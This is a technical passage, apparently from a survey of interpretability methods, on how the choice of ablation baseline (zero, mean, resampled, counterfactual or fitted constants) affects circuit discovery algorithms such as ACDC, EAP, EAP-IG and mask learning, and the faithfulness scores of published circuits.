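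Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. Ablating half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model, lowered its next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak as the replacement value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. In an image classifier, the three constants did about equally well. In RoBERTa, which fills in masked words, the peak did best with half the neurons ablated but worst with 90% ablated, at 6.4% accuracy compared with 10.5% for the mean.

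These differences are small, and the experiments used general data instead of testing circuits for a task. The peak could be a poor choice for a circuit. If a head outputs +1 for one name and −1 for another, the fullest bin contains the value for the slightly more common name, so peak ablation would always indicate that name. The mean would be close to zero and indicate neither.

### Does the constant remove the component or repair the model?

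Choosing a constant to minimise the loss could also repair the damage that the ablation is supposed to measure. Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, uses almost the same operation to repair such damage. Li and Janson describe pruning methods that leave a trained constant in place of a removed block, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* chooses its constants so that the smaller network loses as little performance as possible.

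The main defence of a learned constant is that it adds no new computation to the model. It has the same value on every prompt, so any variation in the circuit's behaviour between prompts must come from components that are still running. This is correct, but the constant can still supply any part of the behaviour that is the same on every prompt.

The mean over IOI prompts retains the information that a name is repeated. A constant fitted to those prompts may convey this information even more strongly, because gradient descent optimizes the constant to improve performance on them. If the repetition is part of what the circuit is meant to explain, the researcher would need to fit the constants on a broader set of prompts.

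A constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model that kept many unused mechanisms would waste capacity. However, when researchers ablate the main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small on IOI, other heads take over, so the model does have some redundancy.

In the three-module example from *Causal scrubbing*, the model switches from M2 to M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean were 3 instead of zero, mean ablation wouldn't trigger the switch, and M2 would look important. Optimal ablation could still learn zero as the replacement value, which would trigger the switch and make M2 look almost irrelevant. That result would correctly answer Li and Janson's question, since the model could do well without M2, but it would misdescribe how the model normally works.

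*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a related problem that affects every baseline. It studies self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one, and finds later neurons that act as counterweights, opposing a component in the intact model and stopping when it is ablated. If a component adds 3 to the logit difference and its counterweight subtracts 1, ablating the component removes both effects, so the logit difference falls by only 2. The paper treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention. A fitted constant would presumably be another dose, chosen because it does little harm, and it wouldn't separate the component's contribution from the counterweight's.

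The optimal loss gap can therefore overstate the effect of deleting a component if every constant gives the rest of the model misleading input. It can also understate the component's usual role if the constant causes another component to take over that role.

### Overfitting and held-out data

Fitting constants also raises the risk of overfitting. The heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small need about 18,000 fitted numbers, and Li and Janson's search chooses the circuit and the constants together. To compare search methods fairly, they discard the constants from the search and refit them for each finished circuit, starting from the means. This treats every circuit the same way, but it doesn't test the constants on new data.

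They fitted constants to random circuits to test whether the constants could make any set of components perform the task. The circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for greater-than. The table gives the loss for the random circuits and for the circuits their search found.

| Baseline | IOI, random | IOI, search | Greater-than, random | Greater-than, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
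| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| Counterfactual patching | 4.264 | 0.191 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

With optimal ablation, random IOI circuits still have about 15 times the loss of the circuits from the search, so fitted constants can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary components. They do lower the random circuits' loss by 40% compared with mean ablation, probably by supplying information common to all IOI prompts, such as which names are likely in general.

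Li and Janson fitted these constants for only 200 batches to save time, although a smaller check suggested that more training would help the random circuits only a little. The test also leaves out the harder case of a circuit that has most of the right components but lacks one step. Constants might compensate for that step even if they can't make a random circuit work.

The only held-out test in the paper is on factual recall. Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%. On the test prompts, the intact model gave the right answer a probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%.

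The constant also distinguished the components that matter more clearly than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

The subject's earlier tokens seem to matter more than Meng and colleagues thought, which casts doubt on their conclusion that MLPs do much of the recall at the subject's last token. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at the last token recovered 19.3%, over half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all the subject's tokens. With the constant, it recovered 11.1%, under a third of the 35.2% recovered at all the tokens.

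These results show that a fitted constant can work on facts it wasn't fitted to. They are weaker evidence about circuits, where the researcher fits many constants together and also selects the edges. Li and Janson report no held-out split for their circuit experiments. A direct test would be to choose the circuit and fit its constants on one set of templates, then measure the loss on templates not used in either step.

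### The best case and the worst case

Optimal ablation hasn't displaced simpler constants. Li and Subramani cite it among the available methods in their 2026 study but don't use it.

Some researchers now optimise ablations to do as much damage as possible, rather than as little. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into small subcomponents and estimates how important each one is on a given input. Ideally, ablating any combination of the unimportant ones, fully or partly, would leave the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

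Optimal ablation passes a circuit if at least one set of constants lets it do the task, whereas the adversarial test requires the explanation to hold even for the most damaging combination of removals that its search can find. Such a test would help expose a circuit that works only because its complement has a convenient value. The adversarial search varies how much of each subcomponent to remove, between limits set by the subcomponent's estimated importance. A search for the most harmful constant would need its own limit, because a large enough value in almost any component would disrupt the model.

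## How do circuit discovery algorithms use the baseline?

A circuit discovery algorithm picks a few hundred edges from tens of thousands by measuring or estimating how the output would change if an edge carried the baseline instead of its usual signal. Some algorithms run the ablated model once for every edge, while others estimate the result from gradients or adjust all the edges together. Each uses the baseline at a different point in its calculation, which limits the baselines it can use.

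### ACDC removes edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) to follow the steps by which researchers had found circuits by hand. It takes a set of task prompts, a baseline and a threshold τ. It begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, treating each node's incoming edges in turn:

1. It replaces the signal on one edge with the baseline.
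2. It runs the model and measures the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.

If *H* is the circuit so far and *M* the full model, ACDC removes edge *e* when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Suppose ACDC's threshold τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.050. If mean-ablating an edge raises the divergence to 0.055, ACDC removes the edge. If zero-ablating it raises the divergence to 0.070 because later components depended on the edge's constant part, ACDC keeps it.

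The baseline also affects later decisions, because a removed edge still carries the baseline value. By the end of the search, ACDC is testing edges in a model where baselines have already replaced most signals. The threshold applies to each increase in divergence separately, so small increases can add up. A hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005 would raise it by 0.5 in total, even if each increase is below the threshold.

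Conmy and colleagues mostly used activations from corrupted prompts as the baseline. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. The baseline mattered much more in two tiny transformers that a tool called tracr had compiled from known programs. ACDC did poorly on them with corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros, at any positive threshold. This is probably because some signals in a compiled program are the same on every input. Corrupted prompts leave such signals unchanged, so the edges that carry them look unimportant. Mean ablation would also leave them unchanged.

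### Extracting a circuit as a smaller model

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, adapt this procedure to make models smaller. They test whole heads and MLPs instead of edges, which takes at most 156 tests in GPT-2 small. They then delete the components that fail the test, whereas ACDC leaves the model at its original size and usually slows it down.

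The baseline determines what remains of a component after the algorithm deletes it. Zero ablation leaves nothing, while mean ablation leaves the component's average output as a bias, which has far fewer parameters than the component itself.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation on acronym prediction, in which GPT-2 small completes "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a submodel 33% smaller than the original kept all the MLPs but only two attention heads, and still reached 100% accuracy. Another submodel, 66% smaller than the original, reached 83.6%. At the same threshold, mean ablation generally gave the smaller submodel. The size reductions are calculated without the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

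With mean ablation they could shrink the model further on other tasks:

| Task | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Hand-found heads retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 63.7% | 78.6% | 40.0% |
| IOI | 72.3% | 96.5% | 35.7% |
| Greater-than | 82.8% | 99.8% | 25.0% |

The last column shows that most heads from the hand-found circuits are missing. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of these heads contribute little, and that a constant can replace others that seem important under a different baseline. They averaged over prompts from the task itself, so the constants can supply any information that all those prompts share. This is useful for building a small model for one task, but it can hide steps that heads perform in the original model, which makes it harder to learn how that model does the task.

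### EAP estimates every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a linear estimate, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ be the output of node *u* on the current prompt, $z'_u$ the baseline, and $h_v$ the input to node *v*. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

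$$s_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v},$$

where *m* is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. The bracket says how far the ablation would move the signal, and the gradient says how much *m* changes for a small movement in each direction. A negative score predicts that ablating the edge would lower performance. Some papers, including Mueller and colleagues' benchmark paper, subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign.

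All edges out of *u* share the same difference, and all edges into *v* share the same gradient. Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small therefore takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass. If the baseline is a stored mean, the corrupted run is unnecessary. The researcher sorts the edges by score, usually by absolute value, and keeps as many of the top edges as the circuit should contain.

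A small example shows the effect of the baseline. The first two coordinates of the invented name-outputting head indicate that a name is coming and which name it is. Their activation is (2, 1) on a prompt where "Mary" is correct, and their mean over many prompts is (2, 0). Suppose the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, 3).

- With the mean, the difference is (0, −1) and the score is 0 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −3.
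- With zero, the difference is (−2, −1) and the score is −2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −4.

With the zero baseline, the head's constant first coordinate also contributes to its score. In general, the score with the zero baseline equals the score with the mean baseline minus $\mu_u^\top \partial m / \partial h_v$, which here is 1. A head with a large constant output can therefore rank high under the zero baseline even if it carries no information that distinguishes between prompts.

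### Why resampling and the mean give the same EAP score

Suppose the baseline is a random draw *Z* from the reference distribution, independent of the current prompt. EAP takes its gradient *g* from the intact run, so *g* doesn't depend on *Z*, and the average score over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[(Z - z_u)^\top g\right] = (\mathbb{E}[Z] - z_u)^\top g = (\mu_u - z_u)^\top g.$$

The average of EAP's scores over resampled draws equals its score with the mean, because EAP ignores the curvature that makes actual resampling differ from mean ablation. In the example, a draw is (2, 1) or (2, −1) equally often, and the scores of 0 and −6 average to −3. A researcher who wants resampled scores from EAP might as well use the mean, which needs no repeated draws. The equality holds for signed scores, but if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, draws that move the signal in opposite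 directions no longer cancel.

Paired prompts break the equality because the replacement depends on the prompt. If each prompt's partner swaps the roles of the names, the replacement here is always (2, −1) and the score is −6, twice as large as with the mean. On prompts where "John" is correct, the replacement is (2, 1), so the average of all the replacements is still (2, 0). What matters is how they vary together with the gradient. Averaged over prompts, the part of the score that contains the replacement is

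$$\mathbb{E}\left[z'^\top g\right] = \mathbb{E}[z']^\top\, \mathbb{E}[g] + \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(z'_i, g_i).$$

Independent draws make the covariances zero. With the paired prompts, the gradient is (0.5, −3) when "John" is correct, because the logit difference now favours the other name. The replacement's second coordinate always has the opposite sign to the gradient's, so their covariance is −3, which is the whole gap between −3 and −6.

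### How accurate is the linear estimate?

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the measured effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two correlated fairly weakly (*R*² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. For the outlying edges they examined, the output changed nonlinearly as they moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean value poorly predicted the total change.

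EAP nevertheless matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It only has to rank edges, so it can tolerate large errors in its estimates of their effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. They also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

The error should also depend on the distance between the activation and the baseline, because the leading term that a linear estimate leaves out grows with the square of that distance. If *S* is the covariance matrix of the activation and μ is its mean, the average squared distance from the activation is tr(*S*) to the mean, 2 tr(*S*) to an independent draw, and tr(*S*) + ‖μ‖² to zero. In the example, these are 1, 2 and 5. EAP is therefore likely to predict the effect of mean ablation more accurately than that of zero ablation when a component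 has a large constant output.

EAP doesn't work with KL divergence as the measure. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### EAP-IG averages gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, calculates the gradient at several points between the baseline and the actual value and uses the average. For a component's own activation, the score becomes

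$$s_u = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u}\right|_{z'_u + \frac{k}{K}(z_u - z'_u)},$$

where *K* is the number of steps. The baseline now appears twice, in the difference and as the starting point of the path. Since most points on the path lie away from the intact run, the gradient of the KL divergence is no longer zero everywhere.

The averaging argument for EAP fails here because the gradients depend on the replacement. Suppose performance is *z*², the current activation is 1, and the reference activations are +1 and −1 equally often, so their mean is 0.

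| Baseline | True change | EAP | EAP-IG with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Resampled, averaged | 0 | −2 | 0 |

EAP gives the same wrong answer for both baselines. EAP-IG gives the right answer for each, and so separates them.

There are two versions of the path. Mueller and colleagues call one EAP-IG-activations and credit it to Marks and colleagues. It changes the activations themselves, one layer at a time, and can start from any vector, including a mean. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG-inputs, changes the token embeddings from those of the corrupted prompt to those of the clean one, and the model computes every activation along the way. This path can't start from a mean activation, because in general no input produces it. Averaging the embeddings wouldn't help, since a component's output for an average embedding isn't its average output.

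The version that starts from the embeddings is also less exact. Arora and colleagues point out that it averages the gradients and then multiplies the average by the component's total change. This is a reasonable approximation if the activation changes at a steady rate along the path, but not if most of the change happens in one step.

### Mask learning mixes the signal with the baseline

ACDC makes each decision in light of the removals before it, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Mask learning considers many edges at once by giving each edge *k* a weight $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1. The receiving node gets

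$$\alpha_k\, z_u + (1 - \alpha_k)\, a_u,$$

where $a_u$ is the baseline. A weight of 1 keeps the edge and a weight of 0 ablates it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to keep the output close to the intact model's while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. At the end, the researcher rounds the weights or keeps the edges with the highest values.

Partial weights produce activations that neither model run contains. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives (2, 0.5) with the mean and (1, 0.5) with zero, which also halves the constant. With the paired replacement (2, −1), the same weight gives (2, 0), which is the mean. Training with paired prompts can therefore produce the same artificial average that critics of mean ablation object to, even though the finished circuit uses only real activations.

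Subnetwork probing, an early method that learns a mask, mixed activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues replaced the zeros with activations from corrupted prompts and trained the mask on KL divergence. Edge pruning, introduced in 2024, learns a mask over edges.

Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling draws the weights at random instead of adjusting them directly, since weights can get stuck between 0 and 1. Each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit. With *w* = θ(1 − θ), the method draws

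- a weight spread evenly between 0 and 1, with probability *w*
- a weight of exactly 1, with probability θ − *w*/2
- a weight of exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − *w*/2.

An edge's average weight is θ. At θ = 0.5, a quarter of the sampled weights fall strictly between 0 and 1, compared with only 9% at θ = 0.9. The method learns from these partial weights, so it focuses mostly on edges whose inclusion in the circuit is uncertain.

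The derivative of performance with respect to a weight is $(z_u - a_u)^\top \partial m / \partial h_v$, which is the EAP score with its sign reversed. EAP evaluates this derivative once, with every weight at 1, while mask learning evaluates it thousands of times with many other edges partly or fully ablated. Mask learning can therefore detect when two edges are substitutes for each other.

On IOI with counterfactual patching, Li and Janson's method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges. Their method also did better than the alternatives under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

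### Costs, and the problem with fitted baselines

The table compares the work each method needs. The figures for EAP-IG assume five steps, as in Mueller and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Passes through the model | Baselines it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per edge, up to 32,491 in GPT-2 small | any value fixed in advance |
| EAP | two forward and one backward, or one of each with a stored mean | any value fixed in advance |
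| EAP-IG-inputs | about 5 forward and 5 backward | activations from another input |
| EAP-IG-activations | about 60 of each in a 12-layer model | any value fixed in advance |
| Mask learning | one forward and one backward per training step, for many steps | fixed or fitted values |

ACDC repeats its passes for the whole set of prompts. It tests each edge once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, or roughly as the square of the number of nodes, though Syed and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of nodes. Memory also limits mask learning. Mueller and colleagues could not run uniform gradient sampling on their larger models with an 80-gigabyte processor, even with one prompt at a time.

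Optimal ablation needs new constants for every circuit, so ACDC would have to refit them before each of its tests. If each refit took 10,000 batches, the number Li and Janson used for a finished circuit, a run on GPT-2 small would take about 325 million batches. EAP has no circuit to fit the constants to when it scores the edges. Li and Janson therefore used counterfactual patching when they searched with ACDC or EAP, and applied optimal ablation only to the resulting circuits. Mask learning avoids both problems because gradient descent can update the constants and the mask together.

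As a compromise, Mueller and colleagues fitted one constant for each component while the rest of the model was intact, then used these constants as baselines in EAP. This makes the search computationally feasible for small models, but the constants are no longer the best ones for any particular circuit.

### Neurons and sparse features as nodes

Some recent pipelines use one baseline to find a circuit and another to test it. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for subject-verb agreement circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They scored each neuron against its activation on the other input when they had pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and against zero when the inputs were unpaired. In both cases they tested the circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it.

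Their best results came from RelP, a scoring method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear ones, fixed at their values on the current prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in their experiments. With paired data, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

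A circuit found with zero ablation but tested with mean ablation can include neurons it doesn't need. In the EAP example, a quarter of the score of −4 came from a constant that mean ablation would have preserved anyway. A neuron whose score came entirely from such a constant could take the place of one that would improve the circuit's test result. Arora and colleagues repeated the unpaired test with zero ablation and reached the same conclusions about which methods work best, so the mismatch doesn't seem to have affected those conclusions.

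Zero has one advantage as a baseline for scoring. With RelP, scores measured from zero add up to the output in each layer, so each score is a share of the total. Arora and colleagues used this to trace how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five tokens. With the mean as baseline, the scores would account only for the difference between the output and its value at the mean.

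Marks and colleagues use a similar procedure to find sparse feature circuits, but their nodes are features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations. The autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The search scores features along a path from the counterfactual activation to the actual one. An error term, which holds whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, can also be a node.

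For sparse features, the reference distribution can matter more than the choice between zero and the mean. A rarely active feature has a mean close to zero over general text, but if every task prompt activates it, replacing its activation with its mean over the task prompts leaves it active.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created MIB to compare discovery methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual patching, regardless of the baseline the method used in its search.

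MIB uses normalised faithfulness *f* and summarises it over all circuit sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. Both give most of their weight to large circuits, since those with under 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range of circuit sizes. A method whose circuits were useless below 2% of the edges and perfect above it would have a CMD of 0.02, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits.

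The table shows the CMD of circuits that EAP found with different baselines. A dash means that fitting the constants took too long.

| Task and model | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.01 | – |

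Counterfactual patching gave the lowest CMD in all 11 combinations of task and model. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because the search and the test then use the same replacements. The result is good evidence for using the same replacements in both, but it does little to show that mean ablation finds the wrong edges.

MIB includes one test that doesn't depend on a baseline. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified, then checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP scored 0.78 with the mean, 0.77 with the fitted constants and 0.73 with counterfactual patching. Counterfactual patching loses its advantage on this test, which doesn't favour it as the others do, but the differences are small and come from a single artificial model.

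Newer methods have improved on the original ones without changing the baseline. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams, all tested with counterfactual patching. One entry averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from edge pruning initialized with EAP-IG scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Another entry dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. It often had the lowest CMD, but did badly on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, with a CMD of 0.45. The scores reported for the older methods match the public test results in the original paper, while the new entries ran on private test prompts, so small gaps between old and new may not mean much.

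In 2026 Arora and colleagues added RelP, again with counterfactual replacements. The average CMD over five tasks in Llama 3.1 was 0.08 for both RelP and EAP with counterfactual replacements, and 0.15 for EAP with mean replacements.

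## How much do circuits and their scores change with the baseline?

A published circuit usually comes with one faithfulness score from one kind of test. Miller and colleagues retested three such circuits with other settings and found that the scores changed a great deal. They describe an ablation experiment by six choices, which the table lists with the settings Wang and colleagues used to get a score of 87% for the IOI circuit.

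| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | heads |
| Type of component | nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Baseline | zero, noise, mean, activation from another input | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies | specified positions |
| Direction | change a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | change a clean run |
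| Set | circuit or complement | complement |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can run a clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Restoring activations is the looser test, because clean information can leave the circuit's nodes along edges that aren't in the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

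### The IOI circuit re-scored

Miller and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' circuit and varied the baseline, the type of component and the treatment of token positions. Resampling activations from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than using the mean over 100 such prompts. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges.

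The type of component ablated (nodes or edges) had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which lets each head in the circuit still send its output to all the others, including those it has no edge to in the circuit. Edge ablation removes these extra connections, so it tests their claim more closely. This stricter test raised the score, to a median well over 100% when edges were ablated at the circuit's specified positions.

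The extra connections must therefore, on balance, reduce the model's preference for the right name. A score above 100% means that the circuit lacks something that reduces this preference in the full model, so it isn't a better result than 87%. Miller and colleagues find this score concerning because edge ablation at specified positions is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed.

Treating every token position alike, instead of using the positions in the circuit's description, lowered the scores. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score than dividing one average logit difference by the other, because individual prompts vary widely.

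### Two more circuits

The docstring circuit is in a small, four-layer attention-only model. The model reads the start of a Python function and its docstring, and has to predict the next parameter name. The original study specified the circuit's edges and token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes without distinguishing positions. The baseline was activations from prompts with other variable names.

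When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the docstring circuit gave the right answer much more often with mean activations than with activations from another prompt. The choice of baseline could therefore have made the circuit's discoverers more or less confident in it. Distinguishing token positions lowered the docstring scores, whereas it had raised the IOI scores. The heads in the docstring circuit are probably important at positions that the circuit's description leaves out.

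The third circuit is from Pythia 2.8B and identifies whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Counterfactual patching always uses a second prompt about an athlete from a different sport. Ablating every component leaves accuracy at about a third, or chance, with mean ablation and at 0% with counterfactual patching. The circuit's accuracy is also 0% with counterfactual patching but far higher with mean ablation.

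A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so it can't be due only to missing information. The ablated components must also be supplying the wrong sport, and the circuit is too weak to outweigh them. The original work aimed to locate where the model retrieves the sport, not to find a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either baseline.

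### One program with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which score is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore used the compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. One of them reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The computation uses only four nodes: the input, the MLP in the first layer, the attention head in the second layer, and the output.

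One edge runs directly from the input to the attention head, which uses it only to get the position of each letter. These positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another string doesn't change the output, and the edge is not part of the circuit. Setting the signal to zero removes the positions and makes the program fail, so the edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation.

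With mean ablation, the edge could be in the circuit or not, depending on how the researcher averages over positions. The position-wise mean at the third letter still encodes "third", so the edge can be left out, whereas a pooled mean gives the head the same vector at every position, so the edge has to stay in. In this model, that choice changes the circuit as much as switching from resampling to zero ablation.

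Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but searched for it using activations from corrupted prompts. All three algorithms they tested seemed to miss some edges. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under ablation with corrupted prompts, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly in this model and in another that reverses a sequence.

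The same mismatch can affect tests on trained models. Researchers often judge a search algorithm by how many components its circuit shares with one found by hand. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by mean-ablating nodes at certain positions, so an algorithm that patches edges from corrupted prompts may find a different circuit without being wrong.

### Different nodes in a trained model

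Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) show in *Circuit Compositions* that the baseline can also change which circuit a search finds in a trained model. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings, such as copying, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask over individual neurons twice, once with zeros as the baseline and once with means. They took the means over prompts for the same operation and used one value at all positions.

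In one study, circuits found with zero ablation were less faithful than those found with mean ablation. The two methods also selected notably different sets of nodes, even where the zero-ablation circuit was highly faithful. Two circuits for the same task can therefore each be faithful under its own baseline yet contain different neurons.

Another experiment by Mondorf and colleagues shows how much a mean can contribute. They ran the copy circuit on prompts that asked for a swap. Its faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 at the symbols where copying and swapping give different results. They infer that the circuit keeps copying even when the prompt asks for something else.

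However, they had set each ablated neuron to its mean over the copying prompts. Every one of those prompts contains the instruction to copy, so the means may have caused the rest of the model to copy regardless of the prompt. Some of the behaviour they attribute to the circuit could come from the baseline.

They also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either circuit and setting the remaining neurons to their means on the first circuit's task. Reversing the order of the two circuits therefore keeps the same neurons but produces a different ablated model.

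### Does the baseline define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should take that prediction as given and cover only the choice between the names.

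This is convincing for the compiled model. The circuit with the positional edge explains the whole program, while the circuit without it explains how the output depends on the letters. Both are correct answers to different questions, so no further experiment could show that one of them is the true circuit.

However, the advice about IOI holds only if the mean is taken over sentences where a name should come next. A mean over general text would remove most of the information that a name comes next, much as zero ablation does.

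The conclusion also doesn't explain every difference Miller and colleagues found. Mean ablation and resampling over the same three-name prompts preserve the same constant information, so they should define the same task, but resampling gave lower scores. This difference must come from how the substituted values affect the rest of the model.

Two baselines that preserve different information can give different scores that are both right, and the researcher has to decide which question to ask. If the baselines preserve the same information and the scores still differ, the result is sensitive to the substituted values. Describing that difference as a change of task would hide a weakness in the test.

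### The baseline also sets the zero point

Even if a circuit's own score stayed the same, its normalised faithfulness would change with the baseline. Rearranging the formula shows by how much:

$$1 - \text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the full model and the circuit. The denominator is the gap between the full model and the fully ablated model, which depends on the baseline. The table shows normalised faithfulness for two circuits in a model with a logit difference of 4. The first circuit's logit difference is 3 and the second's is 5.

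| Fully ablated model | Circuit at 3 | Circuit at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Both circuits' scores differ from the full model's by 1 in every row. As the fully ablated model's score rises from −1 to 2, the difference between the full and ablated models' scores shrinks from 5 to 2, so the circuits' gap of 1 grows from a fifth of that difference to half. Plain faithfulness would stay at 0.75 and 1.25. In a real experiment, the circuit's own score would usually change as well, and the two effects could add up or partly cancel.

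The score could easily be negative, near zero or positive, depending on the baseline. On IOI, patching from prompts with the names swapped gives a negative score, and using means over prompts with three different names gives a score near zero. A mean over unbalanced data could give a positive score. For instance, if "football" is the right answer on most prompts, the mean may preserve a bias toward "football".

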